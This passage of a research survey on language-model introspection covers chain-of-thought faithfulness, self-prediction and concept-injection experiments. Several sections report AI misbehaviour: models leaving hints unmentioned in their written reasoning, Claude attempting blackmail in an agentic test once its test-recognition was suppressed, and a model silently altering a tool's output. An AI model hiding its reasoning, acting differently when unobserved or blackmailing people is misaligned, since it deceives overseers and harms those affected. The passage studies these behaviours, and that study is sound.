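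Steyvers says that models can learn to give explanations that help people judge how uncertain an answer is. This works only if the wording varies with a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model wrote "I'm not sure" only when a name was unfamiliar, it would warn readers about Wilson Brown but not about the novelist.

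## Asking a language model how it reached its answer

Users often ask a chatbot how it got an answer, as well as how sure it is. Until recently, nobody could see enough of what happens inside a language model to check whether its explanation matches the process it used, but researchers can now do this for a few simple tasks.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues, who found the "I don't know" pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced how the model adds two-digit numbers. It used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. On the first, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated features for a sum near 92. The second path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

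The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is how schools teach addition. The reply is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the traced computation contained no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens.

To trace these paths, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce what the language model's neurons do, using 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time. They used features because a single neuron usually does several unrelated jobs. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer. They then dropped features that made little difference and grouped similar ones by hand. The resulting diagram of the computation is called an attribution graph.

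The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested such hypotheses by changing features in Claude itself. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. Volume 1 had appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the last-digit path exists and that Claude uses it outside arithmetic exercises.

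The method doesn't explain the attention patterns, which determine what information the model uses from earlier tokens. The substitute network also doesn't match Claude's activations exactly, and nobody can interpret the difference. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. A step that carries the 1 could be hidden in the part they couldn't interpret, although the two paths can produce 95 without it.

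Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation is wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its weights until it produced correct sums, without requiring any particular method. It learned to explain sums from texts in which people describe carrying the one. "I carried the 1" is therefore a good prediction of what a person would write, however the model got 95. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people also explain their choices with plausible causes learned from their culture.

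This account of the model's explanation is an inference, because the researchers traced how the model produced "95" but not how it produced the explanation. They could test the account directly by changing how the model adds and then asking it again. If the explanation still described carrying the 1, it would not be grounded in how the model adds.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

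Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, and this text, called a chain of thought, can influence the answer. To test whether the chain of thought includes the real influences on the answer, researchers add something to the prompt that will change the answer and check whether it appears in the text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early experiment of this kind by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They gave models example questions in which the correct option always came first. The models then favoured the first option in new questions, but generally gave other reasons for their choice. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also did not mention position when they explained their choice of stockings. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them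 in their written reasoning less than half the time.

Such tests can show more than the experiments on people, because a model can answer the same question twice without remembering the first time. Suppose a model picks a certain option on 10 of 100 questions without a hint. When a hint points to that option, the model picks it on the same 10 questions and on 50 more. Apart from some random variation, the researcher knows which 50 answers the hint changed. If the model mentions the hint when explaining 15 of those answers, it has left out a cause of the other 35.

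Leaving out a cause is different from inventing one, because reasoning that omits the hint may still contain steps that helped to produce the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, provides some evidence that written steps do help. When researchers suppressed part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity, the model did much better on maths problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer directly. The researchers think the text took over storing intermediate results.

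The same researchers tested whether a reason Sonnet 4.5 often gave had affected its behaviour. The model played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. It wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed activation patterns associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

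Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, as its written reasoning had suggested. It was probably not the main one, since the model still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered runs, mostly for ethical reasons. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, the paper describes only individual cases. In one, the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without telling anyone, while an internal pattern for "secret" was active. These cases show that a model can leave such things unsaid, but not how often it does.

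### Predicting its own answers

A model that wrongly describes how it adds might still know other things about itself that an outsider doesn't. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested this by comparing a model with an outsider, as Nisbett and Wilson had done with people. They trained one model to predict its own answers in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. Since both had learned from the same facts, Binder and colleagues concluded that the first had privileged access to information about itself.

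Without this training, most of the models did worse than a rule that always guesses the most common answer. For example, if a model must predict whether each of its answers will start with a vowel, and 70% do not, always guessing "no" is right 70% of the time without any knowledge of particular answers. Only GPT-4o beat this rule, and only slightly. Except for GPT-4o and Llama 70B, the untrained models' predictions also matched their own behaviour no better than they matched another model's.

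Song and colleagues, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), ask whether models can introspect without such training. They also warn that large differences between models make the comparison hard to interpret, because if the second model is worse at learning to predict answers, it will score lower even if the first has no special information.

"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 open models on their knowledge of language, which researchers can measure directly from the probabilities a model assigns to text. A model might, for example, give "the keys are on the table" a higher probability than "the keys is on the table". The researchers then asked the models questions about language and found no evidence of introspection. Correct answers alone would not have shown introspection, because a model can learn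 from grammar books that the second sentence is wrong. The model's answers would also have to reflect its own probabilities where these are unusual.

Both results could be right, since training a model on its own behaviour may create an ability it lacked. But in *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) claim to find privileged access in models without such training. They tested ten models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word among the first ten of its reply without writing the reply first. The models got between 38% and 60% right. Across this and three other tasks, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

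This is weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues' result, because the other models had not been trained on the behavior of the model they were predicting. A stranger would probably predict a woman's next word worse than she would, even if a close friend could predict it as well as she could.

Naphade and colleagues also had models predict which of two options they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it in writing. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same:

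KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Suppose a model chooses the first option 80% of the time after reasoning in writing. If it predicts 70%, the divergence between its choices and its prediction is 0.03. If it chooses that option only 40% of the time when it answers immediately, the divergence between its choices with and without reasoning is 0.33. The prediction is much closer to what the model decides after reasoning than the immediate answer is. Naphade and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-5.2 and took it as proof that models have access to their later decisions.

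Naphade and colleagues' own analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a simpler explanation. When they asked it for a prediction, its attention spread more widely over the text of the dilemma. Copying this attention pattern into runs where the model answered at once reproduced about 24% of the difference between the two kinds of run. They suspect that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may predict its decision through that analysis, without using any information about itself.

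In a further experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, to begin its replies to certain prompts with words chosen at random from a list of 50. They then asked it questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" The model had never seen these questions, but it learned to answer them. Since it could reply only with words from the list, it may have produced the word it associated with the prompt. A correct answer would then result from the habit itself and wouldn't be evidence that the model represented the habit.

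A model could predict its own answers very well, and even have privileged access to them, without having access to how it reaches them. In the addition example, Haiku could silently do the sum and predict that it would answer "95", yet have no information about the two paths that produced that number.

### Thin and thick definitions of introspection

Researchers also disagree about which of these abilities count as introspection. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* criticises a "lightweight" account that Comsa and Shanahan defend. The account resembles Kammerer and Frankish's definition, on which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Their definition doesn't require the system to be conscious or to know more about itself than others do.

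Comsa and Shanahan's test case was a model that estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks the next token. A high temperature tends to produce stranger text. On the lightweight account, the estimate counts as introspection if the temperature setting caused it. Zakharova replies that the model may have inferred the temperature from what it had already written, as any reader could.

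A model's estimate of its own sampling temperature could be grounded without privileged access. Raising the temperature would make the text stranger, and the model's estimate would go up. The estimate would depend on the temperature, but only through text that anyone could read.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), which Song wrote with other colleagues, defends a stricter view on which that is not enough. Its experiments include prompts for a factual or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (a kind of fantasy creature). A crazy sentence about unicorns looks like the product of a high temperature even when the temperature is low. A model that judges by the text should therefore make the same mistakes as an outside reader, which a model with access to the setting should avoid.

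The strict definition is more useful to someone who wants to learn from a model's self-reports what they couldn't learn from the rest of its output. An estimate from the text may be good enough for someone who only wants the right temperature.

Zakharova thinks that privileged access to internal states would still not be enough for introspection, which in her view takes time and needs a subject who persists throughout it. She compares a model's reports with a fictional character's diary, which may be full of self-examination although the character does not exist. The diary at least has a real author, but Zakharova, citing Jonathan Birch, doubts that there is anyone comparable behind a chatbot, because each step of a conversation is a separate computation and different data centres may carry out different steps.

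This argument depends on how much continuity introspection needs. A person with severe amnesia can still report that her head hurts, so a few seconds of continuity may be enough. Within a conversation, a language model can also retrieve activations from earlier tokens, wherever the hardware is. This connects its earlier and later states, but retrieving stored numbers may not amount to the psychological continuity that Zakharova requires.

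She also argues that introspection rules out mistakes about whose state is being judged. Someone with a headache may be wrong about its cause, but not about whose headache it is. A model that judges its state from text could make the same judgement about another system that had written the text. Finally, Zakharova objects that the lightweight account covers many kinds of self-regulation that nobody calls introspection. Schwitzgebel's point about machines that read their own memory registers raises a similar problem for higher-order theories of consciousness.

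Her argument about mistaken identity depends on the factual claim that models base their reports on public text. Researchers can test this by changing the activations while keeping the text the same.

### Which internal states a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports several such tests. The researchers first looked for activation patterns that make a model more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later. They calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, and averaged the result over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

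J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of activations at the layer under study, and h_final is the list at the last layer, from which the model computes its next token. Multiplying h by J and converting the result into a score for each token gives a list of words the model is disposed to use. Because J is an average, it picks out patterns that lead to a word in many contexts, even if the model never uses that word in the current text. The researchers call the space of these patterns the J-space. Typically about 25 of them are active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

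In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. Across 14 categories, these swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers then recorded fuller representations of the same concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

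The text before the answer was identical each time, so these reports did not depend on text alone. But naming a sport is a weak example of self-report, because the model may just have been choosing a word to write. The researchers had also selected the patterns for their tendency to produce words. They did most of this work on Anthropic's models, although Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), mentions that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

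A better example uses the length of a line. Researchers showed the model passages with line breaks at a regular width. When it continued a passage, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have represented their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-space, and changing the patterns for numbers didn't affect the line breaks. The researchers compare this to blindsight. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and it answered "46". Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed its answer to "65".

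A similar experiment shows that a report and the behaviour it describes can depend on different states. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said French when asked which language the passage was in, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. Its report was based on the J-space pattern, not on the process that produces Spanish text. Patients who feel they have raised a paralysed arm are in a similar position, if their reports come from a prediction of the movement.

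This could explain why Haiku gave a wrong account of how it added 36 and 59. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space before the answer, 49, but they don't show how the model added 4 and 17. Haiku's rough estimate and last-digit path are parts of how it carries out a single addition. If they lie outside the J-space, the model can use them without being able to report them, so it gives the textbook method when asked how it got the answer.

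The paper's main experiments did not test this explanation. They used newer models and did not ask how a model had reached a sum. The method also finds only concepts that a single token can express, and no single token means "something near 36 plus something near 60". Swapping number words often failed to change the model's answers, which could mean that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or that the method misses how the model represents them.

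Information in the J-space can also go unreported. The researchers identified pairs of outcomes, in areas such as animal welfare and food prices, where Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one. They then wrote the start of its reply, choosing the other outcome. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that outcome, much as people defended a photograph they had rejected. When the researchers started the reply with a factual error or an opinion that plainly didn't fit the person described, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

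The pattern for "BUT" was much stronger after the choice the model had not preferred than in the other conditions. The researchers interpret this as an unstated objection by the model. It could also mean only that the text differed from what the model would have written. Asking the model whether the choice was its own would be a clearer test.

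## Asking a language model whether its internal activity was altered

In one of several tests that use concept injection, Lindsey asked Claude models whether a choice was their own. Concept injection adds a known pattern to a model's activations, so the researcher knows what has changed inside the model.

### Adding a concept to the activations

The method starts with a pattern for each concept. For bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, at the last token before its reply. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average:

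v_bread = a_bread − average a for other words

The subtraction removes what all these requests have in common, such as the fact that someone is asking for information. What remains is a list of numbers, or vector, that mostly represents bread. Later, while the model works on a different prompt, the researcher adds this vector to its activations h at the same layer:

h_new = h + αv_bread

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of (4, 1, 2) for bread and an average of (1, 1, 3) for other words. The vector for bread would then be the difference, (3, 0, −1). Injecting it at strength α = 2 would change activations of (0, 5, 2) to (6, 5, 0), and all later layers would use the new activations.

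Ferrando and colleagues had used the same operation to make models refuse or answer. Lindsey tested whether a model can detect the operation. In his prompt, he explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model replies. In control runs, he uses the same prompt but adds nothing to the activations.

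### What would count as introspection

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness, beginning with accuracy and grounding. The third, internality, requires the state to affect the report inside the model and not through text the model has already written. In one run with the vector for "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported detecting a thought about amphitheaters. Anyone reading the text before that report could have reached the same conclusion.

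The fourth criterion is metacognitive representation. The model must register that it has a thought, and its report must come from that higher-order representation. Suppose a researcher injects "love" and asks a model what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, and the injection then makes "love" the most likely next word. This report would be accurate, grounded and internal, but the model need not have represented itself as thinking about love. The model that said "rugby" after researchers replaced its pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" may also have answered without representing its own thought.

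Lindsey did not test the fourth criterion directly but relied on the yes-or-no form of his question. The pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection with "yes". If a model says "yes" after injections and "no" otherwise, some process in it must have turned the presence of an unexpected pattern into an answer. Much of the later debate is about what that process is.

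### How often Claude noticed

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models on 50 words and had another model grade the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, with that layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did similarly well, and the others did worse. No released model claimed a detection in 100 runs without an injection.

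These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all runs contain an injection and a model detects 20% of them. Even if its true false-alarm rate were 3%, about the highest compatible with seeing none in 100 runs, 87% of its claims of detection would be right. But a denial would only lower the probability of an injection from 50% to about 45%.

Some failures were close to successes because the injection clearly affected the model's answer, even though the model denied detecting it. With "ocean" injected, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections overwhelmed the model. With "vegetables", it replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and at still higher strengths it often produced gibberish.

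Lindsey also injected concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was "no", to check whether an injection makes a model say "yes" to anything. Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often with the injections than without them. He also tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, in case it had been claiming detections only to bring up the injected concept, such as bread. The model still detected 18% of injections.

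Even a successful reply may be partly confabulated. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense" and said it stood out unnaturally. The researchers can confirm that there was an injection and what it represented, but not that it was intense. Such details may come from the prompt and from what people write about their thoughts.

Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest models in the study, were the best at this task, although capability did not predict success well among the others. Anthropic has released several generations of models since then, so current models may exceed the 20%.

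### Claiming a planted word

To test whether a model knows which words are its own, Lindsey showed it a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then wrote the reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

He then repeated the conversation, but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted reply. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. When it claimed the word as its own, it invented a reason for having thought of it. In one case, it backed away from its explanation, apparently because it found it too strange. Injecting an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the planted reply did not have a similar effect.

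Claude's answer changed when Lindsey altered its earlier activations, so it must partly rely on those to judge whether the planted word was its own, not only on rereading the sentence and working out afresh what it would have said. These activations are good evidence because they normally contain what the model was about to write. Claude usually rejected the planted word until Lindsey tampered with them, whereas the people who defended a photograph they had rejected did so without any such tampering.

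"Intention" may be too strong a word for that record, which could be just a prediction of the next token. Lindsey suggests that the model checks how likely the planted word was, given that prediction. The injection worked best slightly past the model's midpoint and had no effect at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts. The two abilities therefore probably depend on different mechanisms.

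Lindsey tested whether models could control their internal activity as well as monitor it. He told them to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". All of them represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it, though most still represented it somewhat when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the instruction. He acknowledges that this control may not require introspection, since the same mechanism lets a model follow an instruction to write about aquariums.

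### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an alteration in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. A later comparison in the paper puts Qwen's highest rate at only 36.6%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Neither model claimed to detect an alteration in unaltered runs, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

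The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of replies for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Other wrong answers also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when the prompt is just "Name a word", so it may default to that word when it lacks better evidence. Llama almost never answers that prompt with "apple", so its preference remains unexplained.

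Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is, and then confabulate a name. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The wrong names alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because the grader accepted as correct any name related to the injected concept, such as "weather" for "lightning". The names it counted as wrong were therefore bound to look unrelated.

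Three further experiments provide better evidence. In one, Lederman and Mahowald changed the model's acknowledgment of the instructions from "Ok" to the concept itself, such as "Bread." With this clue, Qwen named the concept correctly up to 17.7 percentage points more often, but its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 points. In another, they stopped the injection when Qwen began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but with injections at middle and late layers, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Finally, they measured how far into the reply Qwen named a concept. Wrong names came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

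Qwen's correct answers seem to result from the continuing injection, which makes the model increasingly likely to write about bread. If Qwen had identified bread when it detected the injection, it should be able to name bread early, without further injection. An answer produced by the continuing injection would be accurate and grounded, but it would fail Lindsey's fourth criterion for the same reason as "I am thinking about love".

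Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also stopped the injection early, but they found that the model's stored activations still contained enough information to pick the injected concept from a list. This may support the opposite conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald answer that an injection's effects can persist without the model recognising them as such.

### "Yes, I have hands"

Injections also made models agree with false claims. Using the same kind of prompt as in the main experiment, Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands. At one layer and strength, Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it could feel its hands. At the same setting, it agreed in 16.3% of replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, a claim it always rejected without an injection. At many layers, an injected model was also as likely to report an injection in another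 model as in itself, even though it had no evidence about the other model.

This makes the absence of false alarms less reassuring. Their absence shows that the prompt alone does not make a model say "yes", but an injection might do so without the model detecting anything. It is fairer to compare claims of detection with other strange claims that the model accepts under injection. In these tests, Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought about 30% to 60% of the time, well above its rates for the claims about hands and the cow. Some of its claims therefore probably reflect detection, but it is hard to tell how many.

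The rates also depend heavily on wording. Lederman and Mahowald once argued that models have direct access to injections, because questions about another model produced fewer claims at some layers. They withdrew this argument after finding that a question about the model itself had the same result when the prompt was equally long.

### How an injection turns a "no" into a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey also co-wrote, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind detection in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. They used transcoders, which work much like the substitute network that revealed how Haiku adds.

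Researchers found a two-stage circuit for detecting injected concepts. "Gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. "Evidence carrier" features become more active the further the activations move in a particular direction. They are most common in the layers just after the injection, and different concepts activate different ones. Together, they suppress the gates, which weakens the default "No" and allows the model to report a detection. In Haiku, familiar names suppress the default "I don't know" in a similar way.

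Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the features. When they reset the main gates to their normal values during an injection, Gemma's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injection values in runs without an injection, the false-positive rate was as high as 25.1%. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them had much effect on detection.

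The circuit also helps to answer the objection that injections merely push a model towards "yes". If a single direction produced "yes", moving the activations the opposite way should produce "no". To test this, Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between the two concepts in each pair, in both directions. For 23.3% of pairs, Gemma claimed a detection in both directions. They conclude that a "yes" direction may contribute to the claims but cannot fully explain them.

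Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. To test naming alone, the researchers began Gemma's reply with a claim of detection and let the model fill in the concept. Gemma named the concept correctly 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time after the researchers reset the gates. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from naming, using a different method and model.

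### Preference training and the default "no"

The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, published a version from each stage of its training, so Macar and colleagues could see when the ability appeared. After its initial training on text, the model could not tell runs with an injection from runs without one, and often reported detections in both. The next stage, in which it learned to imitate example replies, did not help. The ability appeared with direct preference optimisation, in which a model trains on two replies to the same request and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. False alarms then fell to about zero, while the model still detected some injections.

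The researchers also trained the model themselves on 5,000 such pairs. Afterwards, its detection rate was 14.4 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate. When they shuffled which reply in each pair counted as better, the gap was only 0.6 points. The ability did not require any particular subject in the training data. It therefore seems to be a side effect of learning to prefer some replies to others, as nobody had trained OLMo to detect injections.

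Gemma's most important gate was also much less responsive to injections before this later training. Preference training may teach a model to answer "no" reliably on ordinary runs, so that an injection has to overcome this default. If the default is too strong, the model will deny injections that have left clear traces in its activations. Macar and colleagues raised Gemma's detection rate on new concepts by about 75 percentage points, without adding false alarms, by training a single vector that they added in every run. They also found that learning to refuse requests makes models report fewer genuine detections.

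Lederman and Mahowald found traces of this kind in runs where Qwen and Llama denied an injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in unaltered runs, but later layers lowered them again. Phillips similarly attributes blindsight to a very strict criterion for saying "yes". Researchers can see the signal in a model before it applies its criterion, but nobody can yet do the same for a patient's experience.

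### Saying where the change happened

A question that cannot be answered with "yes" avoids the bias towards that answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The researchers used only the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply, so the model could not have inferred the answer from its own writing, and they did not need another model to grade the replies.

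They tried six sets of labels: digits, letters and number words, each in normal and shuffled order. The table shows each model's average accuracy across the six sets, with its lowest and highest scores in brackets. Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% (44–65%) | 89% (73–97%) |
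| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% (27–72%) | 63% (13–97%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% (39–84%) | 88% (50–100%) |

All three models did far better than chance, even though they are much smaller than those in the earlier studies. However, Zou and colleagues had selected the 300 concepts that each model located best in preliminary tests, so the table overstates how well the models would do with concepts in general. Llama also gave many false alarms, naming a position in 87% of the runs with shuffled digits and no injection.

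Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The 32 "gate" heads, about 3% to 4% of the heads in each model, influence whether the model names any position. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position.

To separate the two roles, the researchers combined the gate heads' output from one run with the router heads' output from another. For example, the injection might be at the third token in the first run and at the seventh in the second. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. But when the gate heads' output came from a run without an injection, the models often answered "none" even when the router heads supplied a position.

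Macar and colleagues had found almost no role for attention heads in Gemma 3 27B. The two results may be compatible, because the ten-position task requires information to travel from a particular token to the end of the prompt, while Macar and colleagues' injection continued into the reply. The difference suggests that there is no single circuit for reporting injections. Lindsey had already suspected that the simplest explanation of his results was several narrow mechanisms, each suited to a particular question.

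### Can models tell an injection from an odd prompt?

A model that says "yes" after an injection may have noticed only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this by adding a third kind of trial that left the activations alone but put something odd in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X." If models monitor their own activations, they should be able to distinguish an odd prompt from an injection.

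At first, the models could answer only that an injection had occurred or that nothing had happened. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected some injections and gave few false alarms in normal runs, as in Lindsey's study, but they also classified odd prompts as injections. This result is weak evidence on its own, because "injection" was the closest available answer for a model that had detected the odd text.

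Singh and colleagues then added "textual manipulation" as a third answer. Llama's answers were close to chance, and it chose "injection" too often. Gemma mostly said that nothing had happened. Qwen 2.5 72B, which had reported almost no interventions before, now reported a few but did not distinguish the two kinds. The models failed to identify the source of the change, but Llama and Gemma also seem to have lost much of the ability they had shown with two answers, so the more complicated question may have contributed to the failure.

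An experiment by Lindsey suggests that models do not simply mistake injections for text. He injected an unrelated word while a model was reading a sentence. When asked what word it was thinking about, the model often gave one related to the injected word, and when asked to repeat the sentence, it could still copy it exactly. All the Claude models he included did both well above chance. Still, reporting the word or the sentence on request is easier than working out which of them made something seem odd.

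### Labels made from a model's own activations

Singh and colleagues raise a similar objection to a task by Ji-An and colleagues, which is based on neurofeedback, where people learn to control their brain activity by watching a display of it. Ji-An and colleagues choose a direction in the model's activations and score many sentences by how far their activations lie along it, using a weighted sum like that of a linear probe. They give high-scoring sentences one label and low-scoring sentences another. The model sees some labeled sentences, then has to label a new one. Ji-An and colleagues take success as evidence that a model can monitor its own activations, since these determine the labels.

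However, the labels may also follow from what the sentences mean. Some sentences describe wrongdoing, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and others describe harmless acts. In one version, the researchers chose the direction that best separated the two. A model could then do well by noticing that one label goes with bad behaviour, and so could a person who had never seen the model's activations.

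Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling which sentences counted as wrongdoing before calculating the direction. The new direction was still a real property of the activations, but it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The accuracy of two Llama models fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label. In another version of the task, which used the direction along which the activations varied most, a simple classifier that saw only the input to the model's first layer did about as well as the model.

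They found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who asked models to predict whether their activations favoured a fact they had learned or a contradictory claim in the prompt. For one set of labels, Gemma was right 48% of the time, compared with 57% for a classifier given only two names, such as France and Rome.

These results show that success in such tasks is not evidence of privileged access, but they do not show that models lack it. A person who could not report the activity of a random set of her neurons might still know that she was angry. Similarly, the model's failure with an arbitrary direction may tell us little about whether it has privileged access to its other states.

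Singh and colleagues define the requirement for privileged access using mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If t is the text, h the activations and y the correct label, then I(t; y) should be low and I(h; y) high. No task without an injection can meet this requirement literally, because the text fully determines a given model's activations. The first condition must therefore mean that an observer could not easily work out the label from the text. Concept injection meets even the literal requirement, because the same text occurs both with and without an injection.

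### A separate monitor or a sense that something is odd

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access. It requires a second-order process, which takes a representation of another computation in the same system as its input. A model judging whether a film review is positive uses its activations, but nobody says that it is introspecting about them. Singh and colleagues expect a second-order process to have its own circuits and ways of failing. For example, a model might give the right answer with the wrong confidence, as a person can in Fleming and Daw's second-order model. They accept that Macar and colleagues have taken a first step towards finding such circuits, but argue that a general anomaly detector could explain the same results.

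Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, a model that detects a change in its own activations is introspecting if its report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. They argue that the gate heads show that the report meets the last criterion, since information about the altered position can reach the router heads without the model reporting it. They also replaced the labelled tokens with the concept words themselves, without an injection. The models rarely named the right position, so an odd word in the text did not have the same effect as an injected concept.

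This is a good answer to the claim that models merely react to unusual words, but a less convincing one to Singh's demand for a second-order process. Even a smoke alarm with a sensitivity setting has a gate between signal and response, so such a gate need not represent anything about the model's own thinking.

A better test would borrow from the study of brain damage, where researchers look for patients who have lost one ability but kept another. Researchers could use injections and odd prompts that make a model equally likely to write about bread, then disable the circuit that lets it report injections. If the model stopped reporting injections but still pointed out odd prompts and still wrote about bread, the circuit would be doing something other than reading the text. Damage elsewhere in the model should then stop it from noticing odd prompts but leave its reports of injections intact.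 Both results together would be strong evidence for a separate monitor.

If instead the model always lost both abilities together, its reports of injections would probably come from a general ability to detect things that do not fit. The reports would still be grounded, and Zou and colleagues could still call them introspection. But someone who used them to check whether an attacker had tampered with the model's activations would get the same warning when a user had only pasted in a strange email.

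## Training a model to report its confidence truthfully

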